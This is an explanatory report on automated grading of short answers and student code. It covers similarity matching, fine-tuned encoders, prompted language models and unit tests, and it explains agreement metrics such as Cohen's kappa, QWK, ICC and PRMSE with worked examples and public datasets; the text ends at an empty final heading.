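# Automated grading of short answers and programming exercises: agreement with human markers and failure modes

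## How programs mark short answers and code

Automated grading is the use of software to mark students' work. Multiple-choice tests can be marked with little more than an answer key. Written answers and computer programs are harder to mark because students compose them freely. Many systems for marking them now rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples how to turn an input (a student's work) into an output (a mark). In this report, "grader" means a program that assigns marks, and "marker" means a person who does so.

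A short answer is a reply in the student's own words, from a phrase to a paragraph long, that is marked for content, not style. Haller, Aldea and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning*, say that short answers are usually around 50 words long and at most about 100. They add that the student has to supply knowledge instead of copying from a passage, and that the question has to be closed enough to limit what can count as an answer. Essay scoring, a related field, also considers spelling, grammar and coherence.

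*Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviews 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 and separates four things a marker may look for in a student's code: correctness, maintainability (whether the code is simple and free of duplication), readability and documentation. Correctness covers both the result and the method, since a program can produce the right result by a method the teacher did not want, such as a loop where the exercise called for recursion (a function that calls itself).

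### Many right answers, and some half right

In an invented example, a science teacher sets a two-mark question: "Wet washing dries faster on a windy day than on a still day at the same temperature. Why?" The teacher also writes a reference answer to compare with students' answers: "Wind carries away the humid air next to the washing, and water evaporates faster into the drier air that replaces it." One student writes, "The wind blows the damp air away."

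That is correct but incomplete. How many marks it earns depends on the rubric, the written description of what earns each mark or level. Suppose the teacher's rubric has three levels: level 0 for answers that give no relevant effect of the wind, level 1 for answers that state either that wind removes humid air or that water evaporates faster into drier air, and level 2 for answers that state both. The student then gets one mark. A stricter teacher who required the word "evaporation" would give the same answer no marks.

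*The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* (2019) treats differences in what students think, how they word it and how they spell it as separate sources of difficulty. A teacher can list all four right answers to a question about which US state borders Mexico, but can't list every wording of an explanation. Spelling varies too, and a student who writes "electrial stat" for "electrical state" has still understood the point. Wrong answers vary more than right ones. A few misconceptions are common, and many others are rare.

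Researchers have sometimes made the task easier by leaving out certain questions. In *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) built a public collection of science answers that later work has used heavily, with "partially correct incomplete" as one of five labels. They removed questions that depended on charts or graphs, and some that had several unrelated right answers. They also noticed that students often omit details already in the question, so a grader that compares only the student's answer with the reference answer can penalise a student for not repeating the question.

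### Comparison with a reference answer

A program can measure how similar the student's answer is to the reference answer and accept it if the similarity passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the program counts shared words. Apart from "the", the student's answer has five words (wind, blows, damp, air, away). Three of them occur in the reference answer, so it scores 0.6 and fails a threshold of 0.7. The wrong answer "The wind carries humid air to the washing" scores 1.0 and passes, because all six of its counted words occur in the reference answer.

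Better measures of similarity fix part of this problem. A grader can look up related words in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, or derive them from large bodies of text in which words such as "damp" and "humid" appear in similar contexts. With "blows" matched to "carries" and "damp" to "humid", the student's answer also rises to 1.0, which is too high for half an explanation. Dividing by the 17 different words of the reference answer instead gives 0.29. Neither score is based on the rubric. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism more generally in *ALICE*, a benchmark of 16,572 German answers with rubrics. They argue that comparison with the best answer measures only closeness to the top level and gives little signal about answers that are wrong or partly right.

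The method's one large advantage is that it measures a relation between two texts, so a teacher can write a new question and reference answer and use the same program the same day.

### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model that takes in a whole text at once and turns it into numbers. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. *Pre-Training BERT on Domain Resources for Short Answer Grading* (Sung, Dhamecha and colleagues, 2019) describes how to turn BERT into a grader.

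The program first splits the reference answer and the student's answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It joins them into one sequence, with a special token at the front and another between the two answers. BERT converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the version that Sung and colleagues used, and recalculates every vector layer by layer from all the others. "Away" therefore gets different numbers in "blows the damp air away" than in "put the washing away". The front token's vector comes to represent the whole pair. A final classification layer multiplies that vector by a table of weights and produces a probability for each possible mark. For the washing answer, these might be 0.15 for incorrect, 0.60 for partly correct and 0.25 for correct, so the grader would pick partly correct and assign one mark.

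BERT's original training does not involve marks, so developers fine-tune it to grade answers. Todorov, Klunder and Belloni (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Evaluating the Potential of LLMs for Better Short Answer Scoring*. Developers replace the model's output layer with one that fits the marking scale, then run answers that people have already marked through the model. A formula called cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the model assigned to the marker's mark, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This trains the new layer from scratch and adjusts the older ones. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the old weights and trains small additional matrices beside them.

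This takes many marked answers. Sung and colleagues trained on roughly 10,600 to 15,300 per subject, in physiology, American government and two branches of psychology. Their grader compares the student's answer with a reference answer. Other graders use the student's answer alone, so they can learn which content earns marks only from other answers to the same question. *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* gives the example of a question about voltage, where "electrical states" is a sign of a right answer and "battery" of a wrong one, though "battery" may well be right in a question about the power source of an experiment.

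### A score for each rubric level

A classification layer has a fixed set of outputs, which is awkward when one question has three levels and the next has two. Sun and colleagues avoid this by bringing the rubric into the input. Their program pairs the student's answer with the text of each rubric level in turn, so the washing answer goes through the encoder three times: once with the description of level 0, once with level 1 and once with level 2. Each pass yields a single number, the alignment score *z*, which should be high when the description fits the answer. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

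$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Here *j* is the given level and *k* runs over all the levels of the question's rubric. Suppose the washing answer gets scores of 0, 2 and 1 for levels 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the grader picks level 1.

In training, the loss for one answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the marker's level. If the marker also chose level 1, the loss is 0.41. If the marker chose level 2, the loss is 1.41, and training will raise the score for level 2 and lower the others. The levels have to compete in rubrics like this one because an answer that meets the description of level 2 also meets that of level 1, so a program that judged each level separately would often accept both. Sun and colleagues found that such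 overlap between neighbouring levels was common in their rubrics. Separate yes-or-no decisions do work for the additive rubrics in some other collections, where the grader sums the points for every item that fits. One limitation of the formula is that the loss depends only on the probability of the marker's level. The loss is the same whether the rest of the probability is one level away or at the far end of the scale, even though a larger error matters more to the student.

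The model is a cross-encoder, which encodes the answer and the rubric level together. This lets it relate "damp air" in the answer directly to "humid air" in the rubric. A bi-encoder would turn each into a separate vector and then compare the vectors, which saves computation when there are thousands of candidates, but the saving is negligible with three rubric levels.

### Prompted language models

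A large language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. To use one as a grader, a teacher or developer writes a prompt with the question, the rubric, the student's answer and an instruction to reply with a level. For the washing answer, the model might write "1", perhaps with a sentence explaining the missing half. This process doesn't change the model's weights. The same model can mark a history answer next, and rewording the rubric immediately changes how the model grades.

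A zero-shot prompt contains no marked examples. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of answers with the marks a person gave them, which gives the model some indication of that marker's standards. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas examples in a prompt affect only the reply to that prompt. Sun and colleagues used three kinds of zero-shot prompt: one gave only the names of the levels, one gave the full rubric text, and one added the question and a sample solution.

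The wording of the instruction determines what gets marked, and mistakes in it can go unnoticed. Todorov and colleagues tried putting an instruction before the answers they fed to BERT. It covered grammar and lexical variability as well as relevance to the task, although the first two should not count under the usual definition of a short answer.

These methods arrived in roughly the order of the washing example. According to Haller and colleagues, the field began with features, such as shared words or sentence structure, that experts chose and programmed one by one. It then moved to word embeddings (vectors for single words) and networks that process a sentence word by word, and later to models like BERT. BERT-type graders date from 2019, with the work of Sung and colleagues. In *Investigating Transformers for Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Camus and Filighera (2020) fine-tuned a range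 of models related to BERT on the answers from the 2013 collection. Prompted graders followed from 2023, when Kortemeyer tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning in a trial cited by Todorov and colleagues. Prompting has not replaced fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues ran both side by side in 2026, and some of their fine-tuned encoders were small versions of the language model Llama that output a score instead of text.

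### Unseen answers and unseen questions

It is easier for a program to grade an answer if it has already trained on marked answers to the same question. Dzikovska and colleagues tested programs under three conditions to account for this. For *unseen answers*, they held back some of the answers to each question and used the rest for training. For *unseen questions*, they held back every answer to certain questions, though the training data still covered the same subjects. For *unseen domains*, they held back whole science topics.

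Sun and colleagues did much the same with 112 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. They drew 22 questions at random and kept all 3,096 answers to them out of training. They split the answers to the other 90 questions into 10,781 for training and 2,695 for the unseen-answers test.

Whether results on unseen answers or unseen questions matter more depends on who is marking. Haller and colleagues point out that courses with stable content tend to reuse their questions, and so build up marked answers to each one; for them, results on unseen answers matter more. A teacher who writes a fresh test every term works with unseen questions, and a good result on unseen answers is weak evidence of how a fine-tuned grader will do there. A zero-shot prompted grader is given no marked answers, so every question is unseen in that sense. This is less certain for older public collections,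 because their answers and labels have been available for years and may be in the model's training text.

### Unit tests, rubrics and code

Most code graders run the student's program without examining its source. A unit test runs the program on a set input and compares the output with the expected one. This was the main way to check correctness in the papers that Messer and colleagues reviewed. Where unit tests apply, their results are hard to dispute, because a wrong result on an awkward input shows up however tidy the code looks. However, teachers have to write a thorough set of tests, and students have to use exactly the prescribed function names and output format or their working code will fail. Some students also write the expected outputs straight into their programs, which is one reason for teachers to keep tests hidden until after the deadline. Memon (2025) notes in *Evaluating Generative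 AI for CS1 Code Grading* that a test either passes or fails, without partial marks.

Unit tests and human markers can give very different scores to the same program. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java exercise in which students had to write a method that reads cricket players from a file and returns them as a list. The rubric has nine steps of one mark each, from creating an empty list to closing the file and returning the result. One student got the first step wrong by trying to create a `List` directly, which Java does not allow, and did the rest correctly. The markers gave 8 out of 9. But the compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects that line, so no unit test could run and tests alone would give 0. Tests can also be too lenient. A student who forgets to close the file still returns the right list, so a test that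 compares lists gives full marks.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can catch some of what tests miss. Style checkers find badly formatted lines and missing comments, and complexity measures count the branches in a program. A grader can also compare the structure of a student's code with that of a model solution. This has the same weakness as comparing a short answer with a reference answer, because a good program may look nothing like the model.

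A prompted grader works from the text of the code and a rubric. Pathak and colleagues tried applying the whole rubric at once, applying one rubric item at a time (which takes more computation), and taking a majority vote over several gradings. Memon compares this direct marking with a "reverse" method, in which the model first repairs the program and then bases the mark on the number and nature of the repairs. In the cricket exercise, the only repair is to replace `List` with `ArrayList`, so the deduction would be small. Models can also be fine-tuned to grade code. *Leveraging BART to Assess CS1 C++ Programming Assignments using Rubric-based Criteria* (2026) trains a model of moderate size on an instructor's grades and tests whether it helps to spread the training target over several grades for borderline programs.

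A language model given only a program's text predicts what the program does without running it. It can therefore give credit for a sound idea in code that will not compile, and can comment on names or needless complexity, but it may overlook a fault that a single test run would expose. It may also report faults that do not exist, a problem that *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) mentions in its survey of earlier work.

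Some systems therefore combine a language model with conventional tools. Pathak and colleagues instruct the model to ignore syntax errors and leave those to a compiler. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) describes a system that runs conventional unit tests and uses a language model to criticise the quality of the code and write explanations. This division of labour is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much each part counts, and that decision largely determines the mark for a program that passes every test but is poorly written.

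Unit tests are least useful when the right answer depends on a student's own earlier choices. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) built a prompted grader for such work in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix code, its output, charts and prose. In their running example, a student removes one input from a predictive model whose inputs include the number of bedrooms, retrains the model, and interprets the change in error. The student could reasonably remove any of several inputs, and the correct interpretation depends on which one they choose.

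In the system built by Hajizada and colleagues, a language model writes a rubric from the teacher's reference solution. A second call then loosens the rubric so that, for example, a criterion requiring students to remove the number of bedrooms instead accepts any input they can justify. Staff check the rubric before marking begins. For each student, the grader puts linked questions into a single prompt with the code, printed results, charts and text, so that it can mark an interpretation in light of the student's earlier choice and deduct only once for a carried-over mistake. It leaves out the reference solution by default, because including it would bias the marks towards one approach. The model must reply in a fixed format with a score, feedback, a confidence level and a flag for human review. The confidence level is a word the model generates, not a value calculated over all possible marks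 like an encoder's softmax probabilities. It determines which answers staff review first, but staff check every score before it reaches a student.

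## What agreement with a human marker means and how it is measured

Researchers usually judge an automated grader by running it on answers that a person has already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. Interpreting the comparison is harder than making it, because a mark can be good or bad in two ways.

Reliability means that the same work gets the same mark, whoever marks it and whenever they do so. Validity is whether the mark reflects what the student knows. A program that gave one mark for every ten words would be perfectly reliable but nearly useless for testing whether students understand evaporation. A mark can hardly be valid without being reliable, because if it depends on who marks the script, part of it has nothing to do with the student.

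Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, measured the consistency of models' scores separately from their agreement with the collection's labels. They had three language models score 996 answers from the 2013 science collection, three times each. The scores from one model, Qianwen, were very stable, with a reliability of 0.98 out of 1 when averaged over the three runs. But Qianwen was consistently severe. When Zhao and Li counted 3 or more points out of 4 as "correct", it gave that many points to only half of the answers that the collection labels correct.

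Agreement with a human marker is evidence of an automated grader's validity only to the extent that the marker's own marks are valid. If markers give long answers higher marks than they deserve, a grader with the same bias will tend to agree with them.

### Two graders that are right equally often

Suppose a teacher gives each of 100 answers a mark of 0, 1 or 2, and two graders mark the same answers. Each row below shows how the graders marked the answers that got a particular mark from the teacher.

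| Teacher's mark | A: 0 | A: 1 | A: 2 | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Exact agreement, written $p_o$, is the share of answers that get the same mark from both. It is 80% for either grader. Some of that would happen by luck, since two people who handed out these marks at random would often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

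$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the teacher and the grader each use each mark. The teacher gives 40% zeros, 40% ones and 20% twos. Grader A gives 36%, 44% and 20%, so $p_e$ is 0.40 × 0.36 + 0.40 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.36, and kappa is 0.44 / 0.64 = 0.69. Grader B's kappa is also 0.69.

Yet most students would rather be marked by A. All of A's errors are one mark wide, while B gives full marks to ten answers worth nothing and nothing to ten answers worth full marks. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes this into account by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

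$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of answers to which the teacher gave score *i* and the grader gave score *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Each of Grader A's 20 errors has a weight of 1, for a total of 20, compared with 109.6 expected by chance, so QWK is 1 − 20/109.6 = 0.82. Each of Grader B's 20 errors has a weight of 4, for a total of 80, compared with 112 expected by chance, so QWK is 1 − 80/112 = 0.29.

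Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(m, g)}{\sigma_m \sigma_g}$$

where *m* is the teacher's mark and *g* the grader's. Correlation ignores severity. Suppose the question is marked out of 3, the teacher gives 40 ones, 40 twos and 20 threes, and grader C always gives one mark less than the teacher. The correlation is a perfect 1, and every single mark is wrong.

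The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in versions that treat grader C quite differently. It splits the variation in marks into a part due to differences between answers ($\sigma_a^2$), a part due to some markers being more severe than others ($\sigma_s^2$), and a remainder ($\sigma_e^2$):

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

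Papers often write the ICC for consistency as ICC(3,1) and the ICC for absolute agreement as ICC(2,1). Grader C gets 1 for consistency and 0.53 for absolute agreement. A third version, ICC(3,k), describes the average of several markings and is higher than the ICC for a single marking. None of the three measures how often marks are identical. In Zhao and Li's study, GPT's scores had an ICC(3,k) of 0.98, although pairs of runs gave identical scores to only 36% of answers on average.

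*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* uses absolute agreement to compare three instructors with each other and consistency to compare language models with the instructors. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a constant offset is easy to correct by adding a fixed amount, whereas a wrong ordering of students is not. This is reasonable if someone makes the correction. However, the human and machine figures are not directly comparable, because consistency is unaffected by a model marking uniformly more harshly or leniently than the instructors.

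Two simpler measures are in the same units as the marks. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the grader's mark and the human marker's. Signed bias is the average of the grader's mark minus the marker's, so a negative value means the grader is harsher than the marker on average.

| Measure | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% | 0% |
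| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.32 |
| QWK | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Mean absolute error (marks) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Signed bias (marks) | +0.04 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Grader B has no bias because the ten answers it marks too high cancel out the ten it marks too low. A Bland–Altman analysis exposes such errors by giving the range in which about 95% of the individual differences should fall, calculated as the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. This range is roughly −0.8 to +0.9 marks for grader A and −1.8 to +1.8, nearly the whole scale in either direction, for grader B.

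### How QWK depends on the spread of marks

QWK is the usual headline figure in this field. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, noted that public contests for both essay and short-answer scoring had adopted it while its mathematical properties were still poorly understood. Its behaviour is easier to see in a form that Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses as a close approximation, and which holds exactly for the tables above:

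$$\text{QWK} = r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_m\sigma_g}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_g^2 + (\mu_m - \mu_g)^2}$$

The fraction equals 1 when marker and grader have the same average ($\mu$) and the same spread ($\sigma$), and is smaller otherwise. QWK is therefore the correlation between their marks, reduced if the grader is more severe or lenient than the marker, or uses more or less of the scale. Like any correlation, it also depends on how much the answers differ in quality.

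In a more uniform class, the teacher gives 10 zeros, 80 ones and 10 twos. A grader again gets 80 answers right and misses 20 by one mark, giving five of the zeros a one, five of the ones a zero, five of the ones a two and five of the twos a one. The number and size of the errors are the same as grader A's, but QWK drops from 0.82 to 0.50 because chance alone would now produce much smaller disagreements.

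Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can vary widely even when the rate of exact agreement stays the same. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) constructed two lists of 1,000 essay marks that agree more than 99% of the time but have a QWK of 0.49, because nearly every mark in both lists is a 9. They also altered the results of a trained essay grader that was right 66% of the time and had a QWK of 0.765. When they shifted more of the correct marks to a single middle level, keeping accuracy at 66%, QWK fell to 0.599. When they then moved that block of correct marks to a different level, QWK rose to 0.855.

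In another of their experiments, two people marked each essay, and the automated graders got a higher QWK when trained and tested on the sum of the two marks than on the average. For one essay question, QWK rose from 0.714 to 0.784, although the human marks were the same. Doewes and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger scale, but doubling every mark leaves QWK unchanged. The likelier cause is that an average has to be rounded to a whole mark and a sum does not.

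The formula's fixed quadratic penalty also need not match what the rubric levels mean, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out. If 1 is the pass mark, confusing 0 with 1 matters far more to a student than confusing 1 with 2, but both errors receive the same penalty.

Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK can also be unstable when there are few answers. They recommend variants of the coefficient Gwet's AC2, which is less affected when one mark dominates. All of this criticism comes from essay scoring, though the arithmetic is the same for short answers.

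QWK's dependence on spread is reasonable if the purpose of a test is to tell students apart, because a grader that can't do so in a uniform class has partly failed at that purpose. But QWK is hard to interpret when people compare it between questions or courses with different spreads, or hold all of them to one threshold. Reporting the full table of marks, or at least exact agreement and mean error, removes most of the ambiguity.

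### How well markers agree with each other

The best-known public short answers come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a contest that used school pupils' answers, each marked by two people. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists the agreement between the two markers for four of its questions, with answers of about 50 words. On two questions marked from 0 to 3, QWK is 0.94 and 0.91. On the two marked from 0 to 2, it is 0.76 and 0.69, although the markers gave the same mark to 78% of answers on each. So markers can agree very well on some short answers and only moderately on others in the same collection.

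Agreement between human markers varies more widely in other studies. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) analysed a school English test in which two markers' scores on a short picture description correlated at 0.82. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used longer, handwritten answers from university examinations in nine subjects. Two lecturers independently re-marked 291 rubric items that the course examiner had already marked, and the average QWK between pairs of the three markers was 0.55.

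The evidence on code includes one of the lowest levels of agreement between human markers and one of the highest. The low result comes from *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, for which Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) paid 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral candidates, to grade first-year Java assignments. Students like these grade such work at many universities, but 21 of the 28 had never done it before. They worked in groups of four, with each group grading the same 40 assignments on a scale from F to A++. Messer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form as weighted kappa (1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement) but allows any number of markers. Krippendorff's guideline is that values from 0.667 support tentative conclusions and values above 0.8 are acceptable. The average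 alpha was 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for code elegance, 0.05 for readability and 0.06 for documentation.

Four markers in one group gave the same program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program opened three windows when run, one with no visible function. Two markers deducted heavily for that, and the other two gave more weight to the optional tasks the student had completed.

The markers were also inconsistent with their own earlier grades. Messer and colleagues repeated one assignment from the first batch in the second. Of the 22 markers who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades again, and the correctness grade shifted by an average of 1.8 steps on the grade scale.

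The alpha values probably make the disagreement look worse than it was. About 90% of the assignments got a B− or better, and alpha, like QWK, falls when marks bunch together. Gwet's AC2, calculated from the same grades, averaged between 0.59 and 0.64 for the four criteria, which is much higher than alpha but still below Krippendorff's lower limit. Anyone who switches coefficients, as Albatarni and Elsayed advise, should expect the measured agreement on the same marks to shift this much.

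Three experienced instructors agreed far more closely on the 1,200 short command-line answers in the bash study, with an ICC for absolute agreement of 0.949 and a weighted kappa of 0.948. Their rubric, developed over several terms, listed accepted solutions and the deduction for each common mistake, whereas the Java rubric relied on phrases such as "some tasks are incomplete". The bash answers were also easier to agree on, since about three quarters got either full marks or nothing. This also spread the marks widely, which raises the coefficients. Experience, rubric and task all differ between the two studies, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

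### What a grader can be shown to do

Disagreement between markers limits how good a grader can look. Classical test theory treats each mark as a true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that the answer would get from a large pool of markers. Uto uses this to work out what QWK a perfect grader would reach. Call the reliability of a single marker $\rho_1$, the share of the variation in that person's marks that comes from true scores. If the grader is tested against the average of two markers, whose reliability is $\rho_2$, then

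$$\text{QWK}_{\text{perfect grader}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_2} \qquad \text{QWK}_{\text{human-like grader}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

A human-like grader is one whose errors are as large as a single marker's. Suppose two markers correlate at $\rho_1 = 0.70$. Averaging their marks halves the error variance, which raises the reliability to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 0.82. A perfect grader would correlate with the averaged mark at about 0.91, and a human-like one at about 0.76.

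Both figures are higher than 0.70. A grader can therefore beat the agreement between two markers and still make errors as large as theirs, or larger, because it is compared with an average, which is less noisy than one person's mark. Uto's results on essays by English learners include an example. Averaged over six aspects of writing, the markers' QWK with each other was 0.50. A BERT-type grader reached 0.54, which is above that agreement but below the human-like figure of 0.58 and the ceiling of 0.82. Uto derived these limits for essays and notes that they apply equally to short answers.

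They rest on the assumption that markers' errors are independent. If all markers share a prejudice, that prejudice becomes part of the true score under the theory, and a grader that learned it would appear more accurate. A similar problem arises with a single marker. In the handwriting study, the best fine-tuned model reached a QWK of 0.73 with the course examiner, compared with 0.55 between people, but that examiner had also marked the model's training answers. Tonmoy and colleagues therefore interpret the result as calibration to one examiner's standard. It doesn't show that the model marks better than the two lecturers.

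When human markers barely agree, a low agreement score for an automated grader is hard to interpret, because either the grader or the human marks may be at fault. Markers disagree so much on the readability of Java code that one person's grade is hardly a reference at all. Messer and colleagues reject the argument that a grader only needs to fall within the human range. They consider that a conveniently low standard and say that teachers should improve human marking instead. Having several people mark each test answer would at least make the reference less noisy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a pooled analysis of 890 results, found that human disagreement did not predict which questions were hard for machines.

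Another option is to estimate the grader's error against the true score directly. Casabianca and colleagues, at the testing organisation ETS, examine a measure that does this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(g - T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

*T* is the true score, and *E* is the average over answers. A value of 1 means the grader predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score. Unreliable markers lower QWK but not this measure. Calculating it requires a sample of answers with two human marks, which in the ETS data covered 568 of the 11,532 test takers.

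### Acceptance thresholds

Testing organisations need a rule for when a grader is good enough to use. The most influential one comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Casabianca and colleagues summarise current practice, a grader should meet three conditions:

- QWK or correlation with the marker is at least 0.70.
- QWK with the marker is less than 0.10 below the QWK between two markers.
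- The difference between the grader's and the marker's average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks, is less than 0.15.

The figure of 0.70 was chosen because, at that correlation, the grader accounts for about half the variation in the marker's scores (0.70² = 0.49). Half is a round number, chosen without regard to students or the consequences of a wrong mark.

In the example above, grader A passes the first condition with a QWK of 0.82 and the third with a standardised difference of 0.05. Grader B fails the first. Grader C would pass the first on correlation alone, but it fails the third because its standardised difference is −1.3.

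The second condition can be stricter or looser than the first, depending on the question. On the ASAP question where markers agree with a QWK of 0.94, a grader needs a QWK above 0.84. On the one where they reach 0.69, the second condition requires only 0.59, so the first condition's fixed threshold of 0.70 applies. The grader must then agree with a marker slightly better than a second marker does. Uto's analysis shows that this is possible if the reference is an average of two marks.

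Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, replace one person in a group of markers with a language model and check whether agreement within the group holds up, rather than setting a fixed threshold for agreement. On 631 German answers in economics and medical education, agreement held up or improved for 91 of 103 rubric criteria with the best-performing of 523 combinations of model and prompt. Selecting the best of so many combinations tends to overstate how well it performs. The test is also easier to pass where the human markers already disagreed.

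Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scoring complements human scoring. In those tests, comparing the program's mark with the human's can reveal the program's worst errors. A QWK high enough to justify using the program alongside a human marker is therefore weaker evidence for letting it mark alone.

The thresholds can also miss a poor grader. Casabianca and colleagues report one test question on which a grader had a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised difference of 0.01, both within the limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. And because all three conditions are averages over everyone who answered, they can't reveal a grader that is a quarter of a mark too generous to native speakers and a quarter of a mark too severe to an equal number of second-language students, since the two errors cancel and its average matches the markers'.

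Agreement was only one part of the original framework. Williamson and colleagues also asked whether the grader suits the purpose of the test, whether its marks are related to independent measures of the same ability, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and what consequences they have for different groups of students. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) adds a check that needs no further marking by hand. An answer is changed in a way that should or should not affect its mark, and the grader is tested on whether the mark changes as it should.

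## Tests on public collections of marked short answers

Researchers test many short-answer graders on a few public collections of questions, students' answers and the marks or labels that people gave those answers. This lets different teams compare their programs on the same answers.

### The main collections

| Collection | Answers | Questions | Subject | Marks or labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | about 10,000 | 197 | School science | Two, three or five labels |
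| Beetle | about 3,000 | 56 | Electricity and electronics | Two, three or five labels |
| Mohler | about 2,300 | 80 | Introductory computer science | 0 to 5 |
| ASAP-SAS | about 22,000 | 10 | School science and English | 0 to 2 or 0 to 3 |
| ALICE | 16,572 | 112 | Biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, in German | Three levels |

Most of these figures come from Sun and colleagues and from *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a benchmark of 14 collections of essays and short answers. ASAP-SAS is the short-answer part of the Automated Student Assessment Prize.

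The collections differ greatly in how many answers they have per question. ASAP-SAS has about 2,200, plenty to fine-tune a separate grader for each question, but its ten questions provide little evidence of how a grader would perform on new ones. SciEntsBank has only about 50 answers per question but nearly 200 questions. ALICE is in between, with about 150 answers per question.

SciEntsBank and Beetle make up the collection that Dzikovska and colleagues released in 2013. Schoolchildren wrote the SciEntsBank answers, and students working through a computer tutorial on electric circuits wrote the Beetle answers. Annotators labelled both sets for research, not for class grades. Many studies use a simplified version with three labels (correct, contradictory and incorrect) or only two. These versions count a half-right answer as incorrect, so a high score on them does not show that a grader can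 award partial marks.

Two people marked every answer in the Mohler and ASAP-SAS collections. For ALICE, subject experts scored answers that pupils had written in ordinary lessons. The experts first took part in trial rounds, and their feedback helped to improve the guidelines. The QWK between the experts ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for pupils' use of scientific concepts and from 0.65 to 0.78 for skills such as reasoning.

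A test on any of these collections measures a grader's agreement with one fixed set of labels. A mark that differs from the label counts as wrong, even where a second marker would have agreed with the grader. Students also never receive the marks from these tests, so they can't appeal against them or learn to write what the grader rewards.

### Early results and old answers

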